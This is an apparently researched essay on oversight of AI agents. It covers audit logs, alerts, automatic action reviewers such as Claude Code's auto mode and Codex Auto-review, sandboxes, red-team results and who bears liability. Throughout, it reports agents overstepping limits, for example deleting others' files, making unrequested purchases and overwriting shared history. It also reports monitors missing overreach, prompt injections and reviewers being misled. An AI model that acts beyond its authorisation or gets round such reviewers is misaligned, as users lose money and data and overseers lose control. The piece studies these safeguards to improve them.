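In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 67.0% said they check an agent's reasoning trace, logs or trajectory (the sequence of steps it took). This figure probably overstates how many check an independent record, because a reasoning trace is the agent's own account. More respondents (73.9%) said they review the agent's changes directly, and 39.1% said they use another tool or agent to check them. These answers are self-reported, come from professionals, and don't show how often people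 check or what they find.

Checking the changes is sensible in programming, where a developer can compare the code before and after. It works less well for the traveller. She can't easily see what is missing from her tidied inbox, and she can't tell from it whether the agent read a message without moving it.

Among the 107 respondents who answered the later questions, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed. One interviewee wanted a visual map of the files and folders an agent had passed through and looked at. Existing records were not always usable. Another interviewee found it hard to validate an agent's history of operations, and a third noticed that the reasoning disappeared once the final answer appeared.

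None of the studies of agents described so far measured whether non-expert users open a log after a task, or what they catch when they do. The closest evidence comes from older products that also keep a history of what they record about a person. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin et al., 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Almost half did not know that the companies kept their recordings permanently and let users play them back. Only a quarter said they had ever reviewed any, and very few had deleted one.

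People who do open such a history may not act on it. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke and colleagues (2021) showed 153 people their own records in My Activity, Google's page listing the searches, videos and other activity it has stored about a user. Many were surprised by the amount of detail, but participants tended to be less worried about data collection afterwards, and only 25% said they would change any settings or behaviour.

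People may be more interested in an agent's log than in a list of old searches, because the log can show why a message is missing or a payment went through. They will probably open it after something has visibly gone wrong. They have less reason to look when a task appears to have succeeded, which is when Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most of the mistakes. Farke and colleagues' result also suggests that having a detailed log could reassure the traveller whether or not she checks the entries.

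### Volume and privacy

A user can't realistically read every log entry for long. If the traveller made 20 requests a day and each led to ten actions, about the average for Claude Code, the log would gain 200 entries a day. At five seconds each, she would spend about 17 minutes a day reading them, or nearly two hours a week.

Companies have the same problem on a much larger scale. The Five Eyes agencies warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make logs very big, and that much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. When several agents work together, each may keep only part of the record, so an investigator has to combine the parts to find which agent caused an error. The agencies recommend a single log for everything agents send one another. They also recommend methods that save storage without losing important information, but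 do not specify what an organisation can safely leave out.

Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback for individuals. A complete log of the inbox task would contain a second copy of 200 emails, including the bank statement, along with the traveller's address and the time she would leave home. If she later deleted the bank statement from her mailbox, the copy in the log would remain. The log would also include messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them.

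*Dear diary*, by the security company Kaspersky, examines Computer History, a feature of the ChatGPT app for Apple computers that keeps a detailed log of what the user does. The app stores this log in a freely readable text file. Kaspersky's sample entries include the news sites a user read and the name of a person whose email the user answered. A thief who got hold of the file would have a summary of the user's activity without having to search the computer.

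Agents that operate a screen can create even more revealing records, since a screenshot captures whatever is visible. When Claude uses a browser or computer in Cowork's automatic mode, the check on its actions can include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. In early 2025 OpenAI could retain deleted chats and screenshots from Operator for up to 90 days, compared with 30 days for deleted ChatGPT chats, according to *OpenAI's Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*. OpenAI said it needed the extra time to understand and review possible misuse of a new technology. The reason is understandable, but the data it kept for longer was probably more sensitive.

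One compromise is to record actions without copying their content. The sample log does this by listing message IDs, which are of little use to someone without access to the mailbox. But once the agent has permanently deleted a message, its ID can't be used to find it. The log also wouldn't show whether a reply to a buyer contained a home address. Even without content, a log can contain personal data. Anthropic's event stream always includes users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders and error messages that may repeat part of a request.

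Logs should probably keep more detail about riskier actions. The traveller's log could store the full text of emails the agent sends, because she can't take them back, but only the IDs of newsletters it archives. The log could also drop the text after a few weeks and keep the times and permissions longer.

### Summaries and alerts

Salerno and colleagues conclude that vendors should make important actions, unexpected behaviour and accessed resources easier to find, because showing users more information does not always help them. A summary of the sample log might read "140 messages archived, 1 deletion blocked, 1 email sent, $54 spent." The traveller could read this at a glance and open the entry for the email she had not asked for.

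The reliability of this summary depends on how the product produces it. Ordinary software can count the entries in an independent record, and the totals will be as reliable as the record itself. A summary written by the agent is a self-report, even if it looks like a log. Having a second model summarise the record is safer than asking the agent, but that model can also leave out an important entry.

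A user can miss a mistake even when the total is correct. If the agent had archived the lease along with the newsletters, the summary would still read "140 messages archived." Grouping the messages by sender would make the mistake easier to spot, because a landlord's name would stand out among a dozen shops.

An alert notifies the user of a particular event, so she doesn't have to open the log to find it. Some evidence suggests that this works better than leaving people to check for themselves. In *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi and colleagues gave 23 Android users a tool for managing their apps' permissions. After a week, the participants also began receiving messages about how often apps had accessed their sensitive data. In response, 95% reassessed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further. The study was small and the participants knew they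 were being studied, but they had already had a week to make the same changes without the messages.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend alerts for unusual patterns, which software can detect by comparing an agent's behaviour with fixed rules or its normal activity. An alert can also pause the agent. Without a pause, the alert may arrive too late, since learning within seconds that the agent has sent an email doesn't help the user recall it. Such an alert is more useful when the user can still reverse the action, for example by restoring archived messages or cancelling a booking.

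Alerts can become as tiresome as permission prompts. If the traveller's phone buzzes every time the agent archives a newsletter, she will soon learn to ignore it, as Chrome users did with warnings that were usually false alarms. It would be better to alert her only to payments, deletions, emails to new recipients and changes to the agent's permissions, and to send a daily summary of everything else. The alerts should go to her phone rather than her inbox, where the agent might archive them.

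## Automatic review in place of user approval

An alert, like a permission prompt, is useful only if the user reads it. Automatic review instead has a second model decide whether to allow each action. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. Both companies first offered it to programmers, but Anthropic has since added auto mode to its apps for other work, including web browsing.

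### How auto mode decides

Claude Code sends only some actions to the reviewing model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program first applies the user's rules, so any action she has banned stays blocked. It then lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Most other actions, mainly shell commands and internet requests, go to the reviewer.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the user's written project instructions and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that Claude cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the results because they can contain prompt injections. A separate check scans the results and warns Claude about anything that looks like an injected instruction.

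This protection also limits what the reviewer can detect. If the traveller's mail agent used the same design, the reviewer would see her instruction "archive, don't delete" and could block a call to delete. But if the agent asked to archive 140 messages by ID, the reviewer could not detect that one of them was her lease.

The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check blocks anything doubtful, then a slower check reasons about whatever was blocked and decides whether to allow it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together would have stopped 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

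In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise Claude to overwrite the code's shared history.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data out, destroying files that existed before the session and changing who has access to a system. Users can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but they have to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and their approval normally covers one action. They can also add limits, such as "wait until I review". The reviewer looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so compacting the conversation can remove them, as Yue believes happened with OpenClaw. For users who want a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action.

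When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the rule it broke and looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. If no user is available to prompt, the blocked action does not run and Claude continues working.

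Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To do this, the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Commands that would delete her home folder or a whole disk don't normally go to the reviewer. In a terminal, she gets a prompt, and Claude Code refuses the command if she doesn't answer within two minutes. With Yan's proposed countdown for reversible actions, the agent would instead go ahead if she did nothing.

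Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases, new accounts and permanent deletion in every mode, so Claude could find the traveller a car, but she would have to pay for it herself. Claude must also get explicit permission before it enters potentially sensitive information on a website or changes its own permission settings.

### Sandboxes and undo

Codex runs in a sandbox that, by default, lets it read files, change those in its working folder and run commands there, without internet access. To go beyond these limits, it asks for approval, and under Auto-review a separate Codex agent decides in place of the user. This reviewer has more information than Claude's. According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, it reads shortened tool results and can look things up before deciding.

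*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

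So the sandbox handled most of the actions rather than the reviewer, and once it is on, it needs no judgement from the user. A command inside the sandbox cannot send her files over the internet, even if nobody has noticed that the command is dangerous. The command can still damage files in the working folder, and every exception to the sandbox's restrictions takes some work to set up.

Undoing a command can repair some of that damage. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and tells a reviewing model what changed. Caper keeps the result if the reviewer allows the command and restores the copy if it doesn't.

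This helps because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. The same "clean" command can delete a few temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file it refers to. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool concealed damage, and paired each with a harmless version. Without Caper's report of the effects, the reviewing model blocked commands in 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report, it blocked them in 1.0%, and fewer of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

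They also tested a system that shows the agent its own changes and lets it decide whether to undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% under Caper, which suggests that agents are not the best judges of whether to reverse their own mistakes.

Restoring a saved copy cannot take back a password that has left the computer or an address that the traveller's agent has sent. The agent could show her a draft first, but she would then have to read it.

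### Where auto mode is now the default

Auto mode went from trial to default in under five months. Anthropic introduced it on 24 March as a preview for Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). In late October, Anthropic started to extend this default to most Claude apps on those plans.

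Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan for sessions opened in a terminal or in VS Code, a code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start with manual approval. People who had already chosen another default can keep it.

In Chrome, auto mode is the default wherever Claude's side panel runs as a Cowork session. Anthropic has made that change on its Max and Team plans and is bringing it to Pro, while administrators decide for Enterprise customers. Claude in Chrome probably has many more users without technical training than Claude Code does. Codex users had to turn on Auto-review themselves when Michael and Roesner tested it in early summer.

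### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic defends the new default with its experiment on 1,053 testers and with data from real use. It took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

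These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the rate could be lower in auto mode even if auto mode prevented no harm. For example, suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, with serious harm in 63 of each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 2.4%. The systems might flag more auto-mode sessions if, for instance, blocked actions often triggered a flag. Anthropic's article doesn't give the criteria for flagging or the number of sessions in each group.

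The users may also have differed, because auto mode was still optional at the time. People who chose it may have been more safety-conscious, which would make auto mode look better than it is, or they may have used it for long, risky jobs, which would make it look worse. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but that doesn't rule out either effect.

The comparison is consistent with auto mode reducing harm, but it is weak evidence of how much. Anthropic could measure the effect better by randomly assigning some users to each mode and counting the harm in all their sessions.

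### What outside tests found

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks to test auto mode's reviewer, planting simulated attacks in records of real programming sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic improved the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again. The share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making the improvements, but the reviewer also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic had not seen.

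Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. Even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. In Codex, by contrast, auto-review cut the share of successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

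Yang and colleagues, a university team, tested a more everyday kind of overreach. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 programming tasks, many with vague limits. In one, the user asks the agent to remove old files linked to certain jobs but does not specify whose files. The agent should remove only her own. When the agents went too far, their reviewers approved most of the actions. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions, and did not block the forbidden ones significantly more often.

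The reviewers were only partly to blame. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. When the researchers stated the limit in each request, the reviewers missed far fewer forbidden actions and stopped only 2% to 3% of legitimate ones. Stronger reviewing models did not consistently help.

| Actions tested | Tester | Missed by auto mode | Missed by Auto-review |
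|---|---|---|---|
| **Real overreach by Claude (52 actions)** | Anthropic | 17% | Not tested |
| **Dangerous commands from the tester experiment** | Anthropic | 11% | Not tested |
| **Simulated overreach** | OpenAI | Not tested | 9.7% |
| **Simulated attacks, after improvements** | Apollo Research | 7% | Not tested |
| **Forbidden actions, limit not stated** | Yang and colleagues | 54% | 93% |
| **Forbidden actions, limit stated** | Yang and colleagues | 8% | 20% to 26% |

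The miss rates vary so much because the tests require different judgements. A reviewer that knows little about the user can recognise a command that wipes a database, but it can't work out whose files she meant. Yang and colleagues' figure for auto mode is very rough because it comes from only 24 forbidden actions.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested auto mode on their tasks with concealed damage, using other companies' models in place of Claude and its usual reviewing model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, but in only 6.9% when they kept the same models and had Caper do the reviewing, which shows a weakness in auto mode's design. Because the models were replaced, the 62.7% figure does not measure how often the product people use causes harm.

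### Predicting what the user would decide

Software could also predict the user's answers so that she has fewer requests to review. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a predictor for decisions about sharing data that combines a person's past answers with those of people who decided similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. It needs little history, as its accuracy was 66.9% with no past answers from the person and 77.7% with answers to one to four requests.

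When the predictor answered only in the cases where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time but left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user. It was least accurate on some of the most sensitive data. For payment details, it was right in only 59.1% of cases, mostly because it withheld information that people would have shared.

These results also leave out the decisions people found hardest to settle. The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share" answers, and excluded those where people wanted to be asked again.

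A more basic objection is that past approvals may reflect users' fatigue instead of their preferences, in line with Salerno and colleagues' warning to developers. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a predictor that approved everything would match their decisions 97% of the time without stopping any dangerous actions.

Fatigue probably explains little of the oversharing in Wu, Yang and colleagues' study, which took only about 18 minutes and began with questions about privacy. Participants often misjudged what data a task required. A predictor trained on their decisions can learn these mistakes just as easily, and its accuracy score will not reveal them. Developers could ask users to confirm what the software has learned, or give more weight to decisions made early in a session, but a predictor that only copies users' decisions will still repeat their misunderstandings.

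Auto mode relies on what the user has said, not on a record of what she usually approves. Anthropic considers one earlier approval too little to establish a pattern, though the reviewer sometimes treats it as enough.

### Objections and the vendors' replies

One objection is that users can't see how the reviewer reaches its decisions. When it blocks an action, it usually names a rule instead of explaining the decision. When it approves one, the action goes ahead, so users may never learn that an approval was a mistake. *Ajar* (2026), an outside study, had to get Claude to propose each action before it could record auto mode's decision, and it could not score the actions Claude never proposed. However, Anthropic publishes its default rules and OpenAI has released Auto-review's code, so anyone with the skill can inspect at least part of each system.

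Users also lose some control because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This saves time, but a question such as "whose files do you mean?" would have prevented many of the errors in Yang and colleagues' tests. However, users can see that auto mode is on and switch it off, which they could not do with the hidden approvals that Michael and Roesner found.

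The agent and its reviewer may also make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same company. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used one model for both jobs. If that model takes "old files" to include a colleague's, using it again as the reviewer adds little protection. Trębacz and colleagues argue that separating the roles still helps, because an agent trying to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the action. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the reviewer for a similar reason.

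The miss rates give this concern some support. Auto mode missed 17% of the real cases of Claude overreaching, compared with 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment and 7% of Apollo's attacks, which Claude had not come up with itself. The tests differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

A weakness in the automatic reviewer affects everyone who relies on it, whereas a tired user who approves an action by mistake endangers her own files. The vendor can fix the weakness for everyone at once, but only if someone finds it.

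Most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that sell these products, or from tests they paid for. Anthropic reports that business customers in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach. Independent tests since then have had less favourable results, though they gave the reviewers harder problems.

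Both vendors are fairly open about the limits of automatic review. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who carefully check every action, and intends it for people who would otherwise turn the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. They warn that Auto-review guarantees nothing, cannot monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox and should not be relied on to catch a model that is hiding its intentions.

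Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Chrome, it advises users to watch closely or return to manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Anthropic's own experiment found that people miss most dangerous commands, but the testers faced a stream of technical prompts. The advice is more sensible if users have only a few clear decisions to make. In Claude Code, they can arrange this by staying in auto mode and writing a rule that always prompts them before certain commands.

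### Decisions that still need the user

The user has to state the limits of the task, because neither the agent nor the reviewer can follow a limit it hasn't been given. Stating them may help more than any improvement to the reviewer. When Yang and colleagues repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents tried a forbidden action in 384 runs. The traveller could write "archive newsletters from shops, and leave anything from a person or my landlord". The tests didn't include conversations long enough for compaction to remove such a sentence, so she should still protect the lease with a permission.

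She also has to decide about offers that go beyond the task. A reviewer can tell that a $25 lounge pass was not part of the request, but not whether she would like one. In Yan's experiment, automatically blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the task needed.

Payments and messages to other people should trigger a prompt because she can't reliably take them back and often has information the software lacks. Muse told a buyer that Robb was at home when he was out, which Robb would have known. An airport booking might produce two or three such prompts, few enough for her to read properly.

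Finally, she has to choose which accounts to connect. A reviewer will sometimes approve the wrong action, but the agent cannot transfer money from a bank account it cannot access.

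## Who is responsible when oversight exists only on paper

A prompt before every payment leaves a record that the user agreed, even if she didn't read the prompt. Suppose the traveller's agent, while booking her car, asks to buy a $189-a-year lounge membership it found on the airport's website, which renews automatically. She has already answered forty requests that evening and is looking for her passport, so she taps "Allow" and notices the charge a week later.

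The oversight was complete on paper, since the approval setting was on, the prompt appeared, and the log recorded her approval of the purchase. But nobody had decided that she wanted a membership. The agent's designers relied on her to refuse anything she didn't want, while she relied on the agent to ask only for things she needed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a $54 car, and it also buys an airport lounge membership after she approves a prompt. The log entry could be the same whether or not the prompt made the purchase clear. If the prompt read "Buy airport lounge membership, $189 a year, renews automatically", she could have avoided the charge by reading one line, so much of the blame is hers, although the agent should have booked only the car. If it read "Complete airport booking, $243", which combined the membership with the car, most of the blame belongs to the company that designed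 the prompt.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what was on the traveller's screen. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for emergencies, recommends logs that record what an operator could see when approving a decision. Here, the log would record the exact wording of the prompt and, ideally, how many others the traveller had answered before it.

### Blame and the nearest human

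Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian and that Uber's system switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC*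 (2026) recounts. She may well have been careless, since there were questions about whether she had been watching video, but she did not design the software or disable the emergency braking.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is closer to the case of the $243 prompt. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water. They had to infer the water level from an indirect and misleading reading. The press blamed human error.

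Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. This suggests that when an agent asks a traveller to approve a membership purchase, the prompt can make her easier to blame without giving her much more control. If the agent had bought the membership without asking, most people would have called it the product's mistake.

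Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a legal counterpart, the "liability sink", in which the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue without being the most culpable. This applies more to doctors and safety drivers than to the traveller, who loses $189 but will not be sued over the lounge membership.

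Rules that require human oversight can also shift blame to the person doing the overseeing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents on tools such as those that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The policies relied on people to oversee these tools, but most research suggested that people could not do so reliably. Green argues that such policies let officials adopt a flawed tool because a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

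A company could similarly sell an agent that often tries to buy things nobody asked for, and call the approval prompt the safeguard. Green would instead require government agencies to publish evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a tool. For a consumer agent, the equivalent would be evidence that ordinary users refuse unwanted purchases when they see the company's prompts.

The comparison is limited because defendants do not choose the tools that judges use, whereas the traveller chose her agent. Her oversight also has some value, since people who approved every action in Yan's experiment refused about 60% of the overreach. Green's criticism applies most strongly to a company that keeps relying on user approval after finding in its own tests that users miss most of the danger.

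### The case for holding users responsible

The traveller has more choice than an employed safety driver. She set the task, connected her card and benefits from the agent's work. Only she knows whether she would like a lounge membership. If the vendor had to refund every purchase a user regretted, it would be paying for changes of mind, and might stop its agent from buying anything. Responsibility also gives her a reason to state her limits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, stating limits was enough to keep agents from attempting forbidden actions.

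These are good reasons to hold her responsible for what she controls. But although she asked for a car, the vendor chose how the prompt would describe a membership and how many other prompts would come before it. The vendor also profits from the agent and can spread the cost of mistakes across millions of customers.

A fair division would make the user responsible for what she asked for and for anything clearly described in an approval prompt. The vendor would be responsible for actions outside the task that a reasonably careful user would have missed. Some cases would still be hard, such as when a clear prompt comes after forty others in the same evening.

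This does not settle what the user or the vendor owes to other people. The person Andrew's agent removed from the gym waitlist had not chosen the agent, agreed to its terms or benefited from it. It makes little difference to that person whether Andrew or a vendor was careless, as long as one of them puts it right.

### What the terms of service say

Vendors' terms place most of the responsibility on users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what Dots do and share on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also provide suitable oversight, which includes setting clear instructions and appropriate limits, and reviewing actions and communications. They must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

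The safeguards that official guidance recommends are therefore largely contractual duties for a Dot's user. She probably could not review all of its communications in time, since a Dot keeps working after she closes the app. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of agents in general bear almost the entire burden of oversight, with virtually none of the tools they would need to do it well.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" that Claude takes for them. Users agree that these actions may contain errors or differ from what they intended, and that they should not rely on them without checking independently. As far as the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit is $120, which would not cover the lounge membership.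 Users also agree to cover Anthropic's costs if their use of Claude leads to a claim against the company. Anthropic has separate terms for consumers in the United Kingdom.

Loyal Agents, a project that wants vendors to accept duties of loyalty and care towards users, surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products, including Claude and ChatGPT. All four left the risk with users, and the terms of paid consumer plans were not materially different.

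### What the law says

Terms of service cannot override every legal right. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that covers contracts made by software. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an AI agent can probably bind its user to a purchase under this law, even if no human reviewed it.

The same law lets individuals cancel some transactions made in error if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, and a vendor's terms cannot remove this right. But the model law's text covers errors that a person makes when dealing with someone else's software, such as ordering eleven tickets instead of one on a shop's website, and it is less clear whether it covers a mistake by an agent acting for the buyer. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that confirmation prompts make it less likely that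 a user can cancel, because they provide a chance to correct errors. So even though a prompt failed to stop the traveller from buying the membership, it could still make it harder for her to cancel it.

She might have a separate argument against the vendor. Some lawyers doubt that courts would enforce terms that make users responsible for everything, since US courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts.

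The United Kingdom's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), puts more responsibility on businesses. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. If the lounge company's sales agent had hidden the automatic renewal, the company would be responsible.

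The guidance also covers services that use an agent to find deals for customers, so it may apply to some vendors of personal agents. It does not specify who pays when an agent makes an unwanted purchase that the consumer approved. Ashurst, a law firm, reports that the CMA has separately considered a personal shopping agent that makes purchases for consumers. The CMA's suggested safeguards include confirmation and the business accepting liability for the agent's actions, which implies that a user's approval should not end the business's responsibility. The consumer group Which? says it is not yet known whether refund schemes such as card chargeback would apply to purchases made inside an AI platform.

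The traveller's most useful right may be the ordinary consumer right to cancel, which is not specific to AI. In both the UK and the EU, consumers normally have 14 days to cancel a membership they bought online, although many bookings for a fixed date are exempt. The traveller would not have to prove that anyone had made a mistake.

The EU has no liability law specifically for AI. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent.

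The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses. The traveller might therefore have a claim if a defective agent destroyed her family photos, but not for the $189. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms, but a court can reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault. The manufacturer could argue that she was partly at fault because she approved the deletion of the photos without reading the prompt.

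### Measuring whether oversight works

A record of approvals does not show whether anyone read the prompts, so IMDA recommends that organisations regularly audit their human oversight. One measure is the override rate, which is how often people reject or change an agent's actions. A low rate may mean that people approve everything automatically. Another measure is response time, since very quick answers may be a sign of fatigue or too much trust in the agent.

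Like the approval rate of Claude Code's users, the override rate does not show whether people's decisions are right. In Yan's study, people who were asked about every action refused about 27% of all requests, and random refusals at the same rate would have blocked less than half as much overreach as they did. The override rate can also fall because the agent has improved.

A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. Green cites evidence that US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. The same evidence indicates that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. If a manager set a minimum override rate, staff could meet it by refusing harmless requests.

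Response time is also hard to interpret. The traveller can approve a $54 car in two seconds and be right, while a two-minute delay may only mean that she put down her phone to pack. In Yan's study, people with standing rules took slightly longer over each prompt than those who approved every action, but approved more of the overreach. Response time is most useful in extreme cases, such as when someone approves a long command in half a second.

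IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. This could identify someone who has stopped paying attention, but if nearly everyone approves without reading, it will instead identify the reviewer who does read.

Planted test actions, such as Anthropic's swapped commands or Yan's scripted overreach, measure protection more directly, because the tester knows which requests people should refuse. A good test also counts how many legitimate requests people refuse. The test will overstate protection if the planted actions are easier to spot than real ones, or so common that people expect them.

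Judging one person also takes many tests. Someone who catches eight of ten planted actions could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Combining many people's results gives a more precise figure, which reflects the prompt more than any one user but can help to assign blame. If one person in a hundred approves a planted lounge membership, that person was probably careless, but if ninety do, the prompt is probably at fault.

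A household cannot run a test like this on itself. Vendors could, because they write the prompts and have enough users, but they would need permission before showing customers fake purchases. If they published the results, buyers could compare agents by how well their prompts work.

### Feeling in control

Asking users whether they feel in control is easier, but it is a poor measure of how well they are protected. Yan's participants reported high control in all three designs, with no reliable difference in their ratings. Yet the group with standing rules was the least protected, with 33 of its 35 members approving at least one overreach action. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. Participants also rated their control before seeing a final list of what the assistant had done, so they may have been judging how it felt to make the decisions rather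 than how those decisions turned out.

A feeling of control could also lead people to accept blame too easily. Elish warns that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they are at fault. The traveller might remember tapping "Allow", decide that the $189 was her own mistake, and never ask for the money back.
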